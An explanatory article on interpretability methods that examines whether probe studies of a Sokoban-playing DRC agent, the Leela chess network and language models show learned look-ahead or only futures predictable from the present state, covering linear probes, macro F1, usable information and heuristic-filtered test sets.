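# How probe studies separate learned look-ahead from futures that are predictable from the current state

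## What a planning probe measures, and the networks it has been tried on

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal signals to find out what information they carry. A planning probe predicts future events from those signals, such as which way a game-playing agent will push a box ten steps from now or where a chess piece will land after the opponent replies. Most of the evidence comes from agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and from Leela, a chess network. Researchers have also searched for look-ahead in language models.

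Such probes often predict well, but their success is hard to interpret. Suppose a box stands two squares from a goal with clear floor between them. The agent will very probably push it there, and a rule as crude as "boxes go to the nearest goal" predicts this from the board alone. Such a future is statically predictable, meaning that a fixed, shallow rule gets it right from the current state without working through the steps in between. A probe's success in predicting the push therefore doesn't show that the network worked through those steps.

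### Activations, linear probes and held-out episodes

When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number called an activation. The activations at any one layer form a vector, *g*. A linear probe has a weight vector *w*ₖ for each possible answer *k*, computes the score *w*ₖ · *g* for each, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the network unchanged.

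In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) let a Sokoban agent play each episode (one attempt at one level) to its end and recorded its activations at every step. They then labelled each step with what the agent went on to do, so the labels need no human annotator. These labels depend on the agent's behaviour as well as on the board, so a differently trained agent would produce different labels for the same position.

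Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes, about 107,000 steps, and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. Neighbouring steps in an episode have almost the same board and almost the same future, so if an episode's steps were split between training and testing, a probe could score well by recognising the level.

The probe is deliberately weak because a large classifier that reads the whole board might learn to solve the puzzle itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about the network. The smallest probe that Bush and colleagues used reads 32 activations for one square of the board and has 160 weights, 32 for each of five answers. A larger version reads the three-by-three patch centered on that square and has 1,440 weights.

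If a probe this small succeeds, the information is present at that place in the network, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network may still not use that information, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) caution when they define a probe in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The probe may also put some of its weight on the wrong activations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a Sokoban network unit by unit and concluded that the earlier probes had put weight on units that merely correlate with the plan as well as on units that carry it.

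A probe's failure is an equally narrow result. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict which action the agent would take exactly *n* steps later, for *n* from 1 to 10, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. They inferred that the agent does not store its future as a timed list of actions. Probes that predicted the same future square by square worked far better. A researcher who had tried only the timed list could easily have reported that the agent represents no plan.

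### Why the score is macro F1

The square-by-square labels make accuracy misleading. In many Sokoban levels, the agent never returns to most squares and no box ever crosses them, so their correct label is "never". If 90 of 100 squares are labelled "never" and the other ten are divided among up, down, left and right, a probe that always answers "never" is 90% accurate without using any information from the network.

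F1 avoids this problem by scoring each answer separately. For a given answer, precision *P* is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the answer's true occurrences that the probe correctly identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 values over all the answers, so a rare direction counts as much as the common "never". In the example, the lazy probe has an F1 of about 0.95 on "never" and zero on each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is about 0.19.

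Bush and colleagues adopted macro F1 for this reason, but went back to accuracy for the probes of timed actions, where the classes are more nearly balanced. Macro F1 corrects only for how often each answer occurs, and a rare answer can still be easy to predict. For example, few squares carry the label "right", but a box with a goal directly to its right strongly suggests which squares do.

### Look-ahead, plan and search

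Writers on this subject use "planning" to mean several things. Look-ahead is computation that works out later actions or states and uses them to choose the present action. A plan is a sequence of future actions that the network represents. Search means generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting among them. A chess player who follows one forced line to its end and then plays its first move has looked ahead without searching. A network could also represent a plan without look-ahead, if a stored rule turns the layout of the board directly into a route.

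The Sokoban literature has two working definitions of planning. Research on reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually reserves the term for agents with an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The Sokoban agents are model-free, meaning that nobody built such a component into them. Bush and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement for an explicit model. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It does not matter how the agent makes the predictions.

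Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define causally represented plans and search separately. A plan is causally represented if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, can predict the agent's later action from the present activations *z*ₜ and a hypothetical future state *s*ₖ, so that *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) on average. Second, when an experimenter alters *z*ₜ, the agent's later actions change as *m* predicts. Search requires the agent to choose the highest-value option among competing plans, complete or partial.

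A network that stores one route and follows it, without comparing it with others or checking where it leads, meets the definition of a causally represented plan but fails the middle condition of Bush and colleagues. The looser definition also does not specify where the plan came from, so both tests come out positive even if a fixed rule produced the route that the agent follows. This is the definition's weak point for distinguishing look-ahead from static prediction, and it is why experiments that alter the activations cannot settle the question alone.

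The choice of words affects what each group reports. Bush and colleagues describe their agent's method as resembling a search that runs from the boxes and the goals at once. Taufeeque and colleagues stated in 2024, with low confidence, that a network of the same design does not search. In 2025 they described an algorithm in that network that extends paths from both ends and prunes the bad ones.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

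Sokoban is played on a grid of floor and walls. In the version that Bush and colleagues study, the grid is eight squares by eight, and the agent wins by getting four boxes onto four targets. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays put. Moving into a box pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or a second box blocks the way, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost if that corner is not a target. Sokoban is a popular test of planning because an early push can make a level unwinnable many steps before the problem becomes apparent.

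The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its core is a stack of three recurrent layers, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square, and each square's update depends mainly on the squares around it. The stack runs three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation, and each run is called a "tick". Another connection summarises the whole board and feeds the summary back to every square, since information would otherwise travel only a short distance per tick.

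Bush and colleagues trained this agent for 250 million steps using only reward. It received a bonus for each box pushed onto a target, an equal penalty for each box pushed off one, a large bonus for finishing, and a small penalty per step. It solves nearly all unseen levels of the type it trained on. DRC agents also solve more levels when experimenters hold them still for a few steps at the start, which first led people to suspect that they plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy for about two billion steps. Its input is a small colour image of the board, ten squares by ten, whose outer ring is always wall.

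Because the memory has the layout of the board, a probe can make predictions for one square at a time. Bush and colleagues gave each square two labels. The agent label is the direction in which the agent next enters the square, and the box label is the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off it. Either label is "never" if the event does not occur again before the episode ends. Together, the predictions for all 64 squares make a map of arrows that researchers can draw over the board, and the arrows tend to join into paths from boxes to targets. The map doesn't show when each move will happen. It also covers only the next visit to each square, so it loses information when a route crosses itself.

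The two groups' agent labels differ slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues predict the agent's direction when it leaves a square, while Bush and colleagues predict its direction when it enters. Entry fits the game better because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. Bush and colleagues also found the entry direction somewhat easier to decode than the exit direction. The box labels are the same, so the two groups' box results are safer to compare.

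### Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many continuations before choosing a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the policy network alone, so any look-ahead they found would have to take place inside the network. The policy network takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Without search, it plays far better than most amateurs, though below the best human players.

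Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A language model has one sequence position per word or word fragment, while Leela has one for each of the chessboard's 64 squares, and each square has a vector of 768 activations. Leela normally receives the game's previous positions as well as the current one, but Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly so that it plays equally well from the current position only. Unlike the DRC agent, it therefore carries nothing over from one move to the next.

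An earlier model played games with tree search, and the network learned to reproduce the results. This training rewards a network for looking ahead internally, but it equally rewards using any visual pattern that helps predict the outcome of the search.

The label is the third move in a puzzle's best line of play. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move (a ply), so the third move is the solver's second, played after the opponent's reply. In one of their examples, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The probe is given only the activations for the first position and must predict the rook's move to h4.

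This probe is not linear in the strict sense. For each candidate square *y* it combines the activations on *y* with those on the square where the first move lands, *t*₁:

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax over *y* of (*U h*ᵧ) · (*V h*ₜ₁) + *c*

Here *h* is the activation vector of a square, *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns, *c* is a constant, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece starts from. This form is modeled on how one attention head in Leela's twelfth layer links the same two squares. With 768 activations per square and a rank of 32, *U* and *V* together have about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for the smallest Sokoban probe, so there is more reason to worry that the probe computes part of the answer itself.

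Jenner and colleagues trained on 70% of their puzzles and tested on the rest. They took the labels from the puzzles' solutions rather than from Leela's play, but the two coincide because they kept only puzzles that Leela solves. They report plain accuracy because the answer is one of 64 squares and no square dominates the way "never" does in Sokoban.

Their claim covers a single line of play in tactically complex positions; they did not test whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela does consider alternatives, and that this behaviour varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines cases where look-ahead may run normally inside Leela but learned priors override it, so future moves are represented in the activations but do not determine the move Leela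 plays.

### What a high score leaves open

When a probe on either network predicts the future well, at least four explanations fit:

- The probe did the work. The activations encode the board, and the probe learned to compute the future from that encoding.
- The label is easy. The future follows so directly from the position that a classifier with no access to the network would find it too.
- The network stores a static guess. The predicted future really is in the activations, but a fixed rule put it there from the look of the position, and the network may even act on it.
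- The network looked ahead, working out later steps and choosing its present move in the light of them.

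## Why the future can often be read from the present without any planning

Explanations that involve no look-ahead are plausible in a game like Sokoban because the current position determines much of the future. The rules involve no chance, so the same move on the same board always has the same result. If the agent also always takes the move it gives the highest probability, the rest of the episode follows from the current position, even if the agent has computed none of it in advance.

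### The future as a function of the present

Let *s*ₜ be the state of the game at step *t*, let π be the policy (the rule that turns a state into an action), and let *T* stand for the rules of the game. Then

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ))

If *F* is this combined step, the state two steps ahead is *F*(*F*(*s*ₜ)), and the state *k* steps ahead is *F* applied *k* times to *s*ₜ. Every future move and box position is therefore a function of *s*ₜ. This holds whether the agent always walks left or searches through thousands of variations.

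The DRC agent's next move depends on the board and on its memory, which it builds from earlier observations, so its future is a function of the observation history. The memory can contain information that the current board lacks, such as which of two equally good routes the agent chose earlier, but it contains nothing about the future that the history lacks. If the agent draws its moves at random from its probabilities, the future also depends on draws that have not happened yet, and neither the board nor the activations contain information about those draws.

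Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a model of Sokoban's dynamics, ran each agent inside it for five steps, and gave the result to a neural network that predicted the agent's next five real moves. One agent was IMPALA, which is model-free and which they class as non-planning because agents of its type usually do badly in games that demand planning. The predictions for IMPALA and for a DRC agent were better than predictions based on MuZero's own plans were for MuZero, which searches explicitly. IMPALA's moves were easy to predict because anyone with a good model of the game can run the agent forward in it. Chung and colleagues add that a perfect model would give the exact future without a trained predictor.

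### Why activations cannot add information

Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what processing can do to it. For any function *g*,

*I*(*g*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Anyone who has *X* can compute *g*(*X*), so also having *g*(*X*) adds no information. If *X* is everything the agent has observed, *g*(*X*) is its activations, and *Y* is a future move, then the activations can hold at most as much information about the move as the observations do.

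An agent's hidden states sometimes hold less information about the future than the board does. Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA gave no improvement over the board alone, probably because the blue square had no effect on reward and the agents' representations left it out.

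*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) applies the data processing inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. It proves that BERT's vectors cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is almost certain with real-valued numbers, the vectors contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts only about language, not about BERT. Similarly, a perfect probe in Sokoban would measure how far the board and the policy determine the future. It would score the same on the full observation history as on the activations of any network, trained or not, that maps different histories to different activations.

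Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence and so cannot carry more information than BERT's vectors. They found that BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and attributed the results that should have been impossible to the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data. In practice, a probe measures how easily it can extract the answer.

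### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned ease of extraction into a quantity. Their motivating case is an encrypted message. By Shannon's measure it contains as much information as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns nothing. They therefore define information relative to a set *V* of predictors that the observer can use, for instance all linear classifiers. Each predictor *f* takes an input *x* and gives a probability to each possible answer. The uncertainty that remains about *Y* is the lowest average penalty that any member of *V* can reach:

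*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = minimum over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*)

Here *y* is the true answer, so the penalty is small when the predictor gives the truth a high probability. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) is the same minimum for predictors that receive no input. Usable information is the difference:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Xu and colleagues require that the predictors in *V* be free to ignore their input, which keeps usable information from going below zero. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. With a limited *V*, processing can increase usable information, which violates the inequality. For example, a decrypted message has more usable information than the encrypted one. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information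 more usable. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information by what a Bayesian observer with limited data would learn, and this measure can also violate the inequality.

A linear planning probe estimates the usable information about the future in a network's activations, meaning the information a linear classifier can extract. Planning researchers keep their probes small because a weak probe shows how much of the extraction the network has already done. Pimentel and colleagues instead recommend the strongest probe available, which gives a better estimate of the total information in the activations, but that total is already known to be no greater than what the observations hold.

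A failed probe does not show that information about the future is absent. Bush and colleagues largely failed to decode which action the agent would take at each future step, but the board and the agent's memory determine those actions whenever the agent acts deterministically. The information was there in Shannon's sense, but a linear classifier could use very little of it, even with 10,240 weights.

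If a probe does better on activations than on the board, the network has done some processing that makes the future easier for the probe to predict. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the gain directly by giving the probe a baseline input and then checking how much the activations add. Neither method identifies the kind of processing, because detecting where the walls are and looking ahead both raise usable information about the future.

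### A corridor with a visible target

A corridor of sixteen numbered squares shows how little processing it can take. An agent stands on one square, sees a target on another, and always steps toward it. Let *x* be the agent's position and let *s* be its direction, +1 if the target lies at a higher number and −1 if it lies at a lower one. The policy has to compute only *s*. Until the agent arrives, its position *k* steps ahead is

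*x* + *ks*

An agent on square 4 with its target at square 15 moves in direction +1, so in five steps it will be on square 4 + 5 × 1 = 9.

For any fixed *k*, this is a weighted sum of two present features, with a weight of 1 on *x* and a weight of *k* on *s*. A linear probe that reads both features will learn those weights and predict perfectly. Xu and colleagues show that for linear regression, usable information equals the variance of the label times *R*², the share of that variance which the regression explains. Here *R*² is 1. If the agent was always at least eleven steps from the target, a researcher who trained a separate probe for each distance from one step to eleven would get eleven perfect scores and might report that the agent plans eleven steps ahead. But the network never computes the number 9, which the probe gets from *x* and *s* with one multiplication and one addition.

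At twelve steps the formula gives square 16, but the agent has stopped on 15. The probe also needs the target's position, which is visible on the board, to predict correctly after the agent arrives.

The corridor also shows that when a probe on the activations does better than one on the raw board, this is weak evidence of planning. Suppose the raw input has one set of sixteen numbers marking the agent's square and another marking the target's. A weighted sum of these can give *x* but cannot give *s* for every pair of squares, because *s* depends on which position is larger. A linear probe on the raw input will therefore make errors that a probe on the activations avoids. The network has increased the usable information about square 9 merely by computing which way to step now.

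Chung and colleagues found that hidden states moderately improved predictions of the next five moves for both DRC and IMPALA, their non-planning agent. They suggest that the hidden states may store plans or may describe the current state in a form that is easier to learn from. They did not determine which explanation was right, since that would require examining the computation inside the network.

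### A fork with a distant dead end

Now suppose the corridor splits. Both branches head toward the target, but in each level one of them ends in a wall twelve squares past the fork. The squares next to the fork look the same in every level, so the correct turn depends on which branch is blocked farther on.

A fixed rule can still choose the correct turn if the levels are regular enough. If the wall, when present, always stands on the same square of the right-hand branch, the rule needs to check only that square. If the wall can stand on any of the twelve squares, the rule can count the open squares and turn right when there are twelve, which takes one weighted sum and a threshold. The only difficulty is getting information from distant squares. In the DRC agent, information travels about one square per layer, or nine squares per move, so information about a wall twelve squares away would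 have to pass through the whole-board summary or wait for another move. In Leela, a single attention layer can connect any two squares.

The rule gets into trouble when the branches wind differently in every level, because it no longer has a fixed list of squares to check. One remedy is to store a template for every shape. Each new square of a branch can lie ahead, to the left or to the right of the last, so a branch of twelve squares whose first step is fixed has up to 3¹¹, or about 177,000, possible shapes, before excluding those that run into themselves. The other remedy is to work through the branch:

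1. Mark the first square of the branch as reached.
2. Mark every open square that touches a reached square.
3. Repeat step 2 until the marks arrive at the target or stop spreading.

The procedure takes about as many rounds as the branch has squares. It is look-ahead because it works out where the agent could get to and uses the answer to choose the current turn. Look-ahead becomes necessary when there are too many cases for a compact rule to cover, which a long distance alone doesn't imply.

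A probe trained at the fork does not show whether the network uses a stored template or the marking procedure. Once the network has settled on a turn, its activations contain the direction, because the next move depends on it, and the following squares are as predictable as they were in the corridor. The labels record what the agent does, so the probe would also score perfectly on an agent that always turns right, even though that agent would walk into the dead end in about half the levels. Activations from several squares before the fork are more informative because the agent's move there does not yet depend on the turn. But a habit of turning right would be just as predictable from those squares, so the researcher also has to check that the agent turns correctly in levels of many different shapes.

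### Other sources of easy futures

Forced moves are common in chess. In the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the pawn, so the rules alone are enough to predict it. Guessing that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move would be right for 83% of the puzzles in their final set, compared with 47% in the collection they started from, because many solutions begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures. Their probe predicted the third move, which this rule does not give, but a forced reply leaves fewer branches to consider and so makes the third move easier to guess too.

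A policy with fixed habits is predictable, even if the habits are bad. If an agent always goes for the nearest box, anyone who can measure distances on the board can predict what it will do. Jenner and colleagues describe a similar case in chess, where a network might learn to attack two pieces at once with a knight purely because of how the position looks. The opponent can usually save only one of the pieces, so the capture two moves later is predictable from the same pattern.

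In Sokoban, a box that has just been pushed will often be pushed the same way again. An agent that has just pushed a box to the right is standing directly to its left and can push it right again immediately. To push the box up, it would first have to walk around to the square below, which takes two extra moves and so slightly reduces its reward. Squares on which nothing ever happens are even easier to predict. On these squares, Bush and colleagues' probe of the raw board reached an F1 of 0.90 for the agent's movements and 0.96 for the boxes', although it saw only one square at a time. It reached these scores mostly by answering "never" almost everywhere.

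Present and future decisions may also depend on the same feature, as both did on the direction *s* in the corridor. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens (the word pieces or numbers it outputs one at a time), yet the task requires no planning. If the current number is *n*, the number *k* outputs later is *n* + 2*k*, which is the corridor formula with a step of 2. The current number also has a causal effect on distant outputs, so if an experimenter changed a stored 4 to a 10, the model would continue with 12 and 14. But the model does not choose 6 or 8 to reach 10, and Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later token also shapes what it writes before that token.

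In one study, researchers gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A small probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with a macro F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B at almost every layer. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, at every layer, with those from another prompt. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The probe may have been detecting the story's theme, which makes some animals likelier than others and is also available from earlier tokens. But the swap covered only one token, so the model could already have chosen an animal and stored that choice at another token. Features that a language model computes for the present token and that happen to help with later ones are called breadcrumbs, while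 computing features for the sake of later tokens is called pre-caching.

The combined effect of these sources can be large. Chung and colleagues trained a predictor on 50,000 steps of MuZero's play, giving it only the board and the agent's current move. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 40% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among four directions. With access to MuZero's plans, it did so 87% of the time. The predictor was a sizeable neural network that may have worked out some steps itself, so simple rules may not account for all of the 40%.

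### Static guesses that no simple rule reproduces

A trained network can also guess the future from learned patterns that are too intricate for any simple rule to capture. Leela's training encourages this because it rewards any pattern that helps predict the outcome of a tree search. After enough games, the network might associate thousands of piece configurations with the moves that usually follow. A probe would then find a future move in the activations that a heuristic predictor (a simple rule or weak network used for comparison) would miss, and a researcher could wrongly take this as proof of look-ahead.

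Leela appears to combine stored preferences with computed lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies Leela's output stage to the activations at each layer, which shows the move the network would play if it stopped there. In one puzzle, the network preferred a queen move before the squares had exchanged any information. Its preference then shifted through greedy captures, checks and a quiet rook move, and the correct knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output. Either look-ahead or a set of increasingly refined rules of thumb could produce this sequence.

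In one set of 8,648 chess puzzles, an intermediate layer of Leela had the right move but the final output dropped it. Jenner and colleagues' tests for look-ahead still came out positive on these puzzles, with somewhat weaker causal effects. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, and pushing its activations away from a preference for safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. That preference concerns the current move, so the experiment does not show that Leela stores guesses about later moves.

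A probe alone cannot show whether a decoded future came from a stored guess or from look-ahead. Suppose that one network has a template for every maze in the test set and another marks reachable squares round by round. Both could end with identical activations in their last layer, and every probe on that layer would then get the same score for both. Whether a network looks ahead depends on how it computed the information. Only the second network has to build up the set of reachable squares before the last layer, and the two would also differ in how they handle a maze for which the first has no template. Some designs fall in between. For example, a network might store the outcomes for stretches of four squares and chain three of them together, which is still look-ahead, but with fewer steps.

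## Choosing positions that simple predictors get wrong

A probe's test set usually mixes futures that a simple rule can predict with futures that require more computation, and a single score averages over both. The easiest control is to build a heuristic predictor, find the positions where it guesses wrong, and score the probe on those positions alone. If the probe still does well there, that heuristic cannot explain its success.

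### Scoring the probe on the heuristic's failures

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the label, for example the direction of the agent's next push, and set aside the probe's test episodes.
2. Build the heuristic without using the network's activations. If it has parameters to fit, fit them on the training episodes.
3. Run the heuristic on every test item and mark each answer right or wrong.
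4. Report the probe's accuracy for the two groups separately, along with the size of each group.

The items that the heuristic gets wrong form the residual set. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 future moves, each of them up, down, left or right. The heuristic gets 800 right and the probe gets 900 right. If the probe is right on all 800 moves that the heuristic gets right, it is right on only 100 of the other 200, so its accuracy on the residual set is 50%. Random guessing among the three directions that remain after ruling out the heuristic's wrong answer would be right about 33% of the time. The probe picks up information that the heuristic lacks, but 50% against 33% is a weaker result than 90% overall accuracy.

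This calculation assumes that the probe makes no mistakes where the heuristic is right. Let *h* be the heuristic's accuracy, *r* the probe's accuracy on the moves that the heuristic gets right, and *q* its accuracy on the residual set. The probe's overall accuracy is then

*p* = *hr* + (1 − *h*)*q*

With *p* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, small changes in *r* produce large changes in *q*:

| Probe right where the heuristic is right | Probe right where the heuristic is wrong | Residual accuracy |
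|---|---|---|
| 800 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| 760 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| 700 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 100% |

The two overall scores are therefore consistent with any score from 50% to 100% on the hard moves, and only an item-by-item count can determine the actual figure.

The right chance baseline depends on how the researcher trained the probe. A probe trained on all the moves may have learned only the heuristic, in which case it repeats every mistake and scores zero on the residual set. A probe trained only on the heuristic's failures can learn to rule out the heuristic's answer and guess among the other three directions, which gives an accuracy of one in three. If those directions are not equally common, it can do better by always choosing the most frequent one.

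Moves from the same episode resemble each other. An accuracy of 50% would be five standard errors above one in three if the 200 residual moves were independent. But if they came from a dozen levels, a few familiar layouts could produce the same gap, so the researcher should resample whole levels to estimate the standard error.

A low residual score is harder to interpret, because the positions where a heuristic fails include those where the agent moved randomly. If the agent picked one of the four directions at random on 50 of the 1,000 moves, the heuristic would miss 37 or 38 of those on average. Nearly a fifth of the residual set would then be unpredictable even for a probe with perfect access to the agent's plan.

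### Candidate heuristics

The simplest heuristic always gives the most common answer. For square-by-square labels in Sokoban, that answer is "never", so the heuristic is wrong on exactly the squares that the agent or a box will use. If researchers test a probe only on those squares, a probe that predicts a move on every square of the board is not penalized for its false predictions on unused squares. Researchers therefore have to report the probe's errors on the unused squares as well.

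Repeating the last action works better for moves, because an agent often walks or pushes in a straight line for several steps. This rule requires the previous move, which the DRC agent can remember but the retrained Leela does not get as input. A heuristic should have the same inputs as the network, or the two may differ only because one had more information.

For Sokoban, a natural rule is that each box goes to its nearest target by the shortest route. Taufeeque and colleagues used a distance estimate of this kind in A*, a conventional search program, to find optimal solutions. The estimate adds up the rows and columns between each box and its nearest target, ignoring walls and allowing two boxes to share a target. Even with this estimate, A* took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. A predictor built on the estimate would fail wherever a box has to go around a wall or move out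 of another box's way.

A better rule would find a path around the walls, usually by marking reachable squares round by round, as in the fork example, but that is already look-ahead. A network that looked ahead in the same way would always agree with this rule, so the residual set would contain none of the cases that matter. If the rule is too simple, the residual set will include many futures that a slightly better fixed rule would predict. No choice of rule is neutral, so researchers should report results for several rules and state how many steps of computation each one performs.

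The heuristic also has to predict what the agent does, including its mistakes. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the DRC agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. A nearest-target rule might fail to solve that level and still predict the agent perfectly.

A small network trained on the same episodes can pick up regularities that nobody thought to write down. It also gives a probability for each answer, so a researcher can keep only the items where the right answer had a low probability. Training one network is also a sensible way to combine several rules, because it produces a single top answer for each item. Discarding every item that at least one rule gets right can remove too many. For example, four rules that each always give a different answer ("up", "down", "left" or "right") would together remove all 1,000 moves.

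### The weak-network filter for chess puzzles

Jenner and colleagues used a small network in this way to choose their chess positions. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each puzzle only one move preserves the solver's advantage, and Lichess supplies the best line of play for both sides. Every puzzle they used has a line of at least three moves. Their weak network was Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela has. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

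- **The small network gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.** Many Lichess puzzles are easy to solve by rules of thumb, and this condition removes them. It covers every solver's move in the line, usually two, so a puzzle with a surprising first move and an obvious follow-up drops out.
- **Leela gives each of the solver's moves at least 50%.** Leela's preferred move is then always the correct one. Jenner and colleagues argue that if Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect the best line in its activations. It might have looked ahead along some other line, but a researcher who does not know that line could hardly show this.
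- **The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.** This makes the line forcing. If the opponent had two equally good replies, the solver's next move would depend on which one came, and no probe could reliably predict it from the first position.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%, mainly because the small network could solve so many of the others. The probe found the third move's target square 92% of the time on these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose the cutoffs by judging whether a few puzzles seemed interesting, and did not adjust them based on interpretability results. This guards against picking puzzles that favour the hypothesis, although the exact cutoffs remain a matter of judgement. They did not use Lichess's difficulty ratings, which come from human attempts, because they wanted to measure what is difficult for a neural network.

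The filter is stricter than it may appear because the small network evaluates each move in the position where it is due. For the third move, it sees the board after the first two moves, yet it still gives the correct move a probability of no more than 10%. The probe has to predict that third move from the position before the first move.

The filter has the opposite effect on the second move. It keeps only puzzles in which the small network favours the opponent's reply, so that reply is statically predictable. Cruz used the same puzzles and found that probes could decode the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, although interventions on the squares concerned showed no significant direct effect. Probes would be expected to decode the second move when replies are this easy to predict, so their success is little evidence of look-ahead.

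### What the filter over-represents

The filter raised the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%, mainly because it kept many sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices are harder for the weak network, so more of them pass the filter. The condition on the opponent's reply probably also favors sacrifices, since capturing a newly offered piece is the sort of move that a small network finds.

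The evidence for look-ahead is generally much stronger in puzzles where the first two moves share a square. When Jenner and colleagues split the set, most effects were similar in kind but weaker where the squares differed. The twelfth-layer attention head on which they modelled their probe behaved differently. An attention head passes information between squares, and this one seems to carry it from the third move's square back to the first move's. When the first two moves share a square, cutting this one link typically does more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. When the squares differ, the other links matter more, which suggests that the head may be doing a different job.

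An average over the filtered set therefore mostly reflects sacrifices. If an effect had size 2 where the squares coincide and 0.5 where they differ, it would average about 1.75 on the filtered puzzles, but 1.2 on a set where the squares coincide in 47% of puzzles, as in the original set. Reweighting to the original share would still be an incomplete correction, because the filtered puzzles differ from the original ones in other ways.

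Cruz divided the puzzles more finely, by the pattern of squares on which successive moves land. The twelfth-layer head mattered most in puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, and it was also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate. In puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, no intervention on a single head had a strong effect on Leela. Some of the groups are small, since the cutoff for including one was only 50 puzzles.

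Jenner and colleagues' filter keeps only puzzles that Leela solves, which excludes other positions that may well involve look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied the same criteria and obtained 23,601 solved puzzles, alongside 8,648 whose solutions Leela drops before its final output. Sacrifices were even more common among the dropped solutions, at 87.3%. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy on these puzzles, compared with 90% on the solved ones.

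These biases do little harm to the claim that Leela looks ahead in some complex tactical positions, since that claim can be true even though those positions are rare or mostly involve sacrifices. But the filtered set cannot be used to estimate how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games or in the other 97.5% of the puzzles.

### Ordinary and hard Sokoban levels

In the two Sokoban studies, Bush and colleagues trained and tested their probes on ordinary levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues used hard ones. Both kinds come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues released with the DRC design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They drew the ordinary levels directly from a level generator, then made the medium and hard sets by filtering out levels that trained agents could solve. Taufeeque and colleagues report that these agents were DRC networks, each better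 trained than the last. So the hard levels were also selected because networks failed on them, but those networks were closely related to the agent under study.

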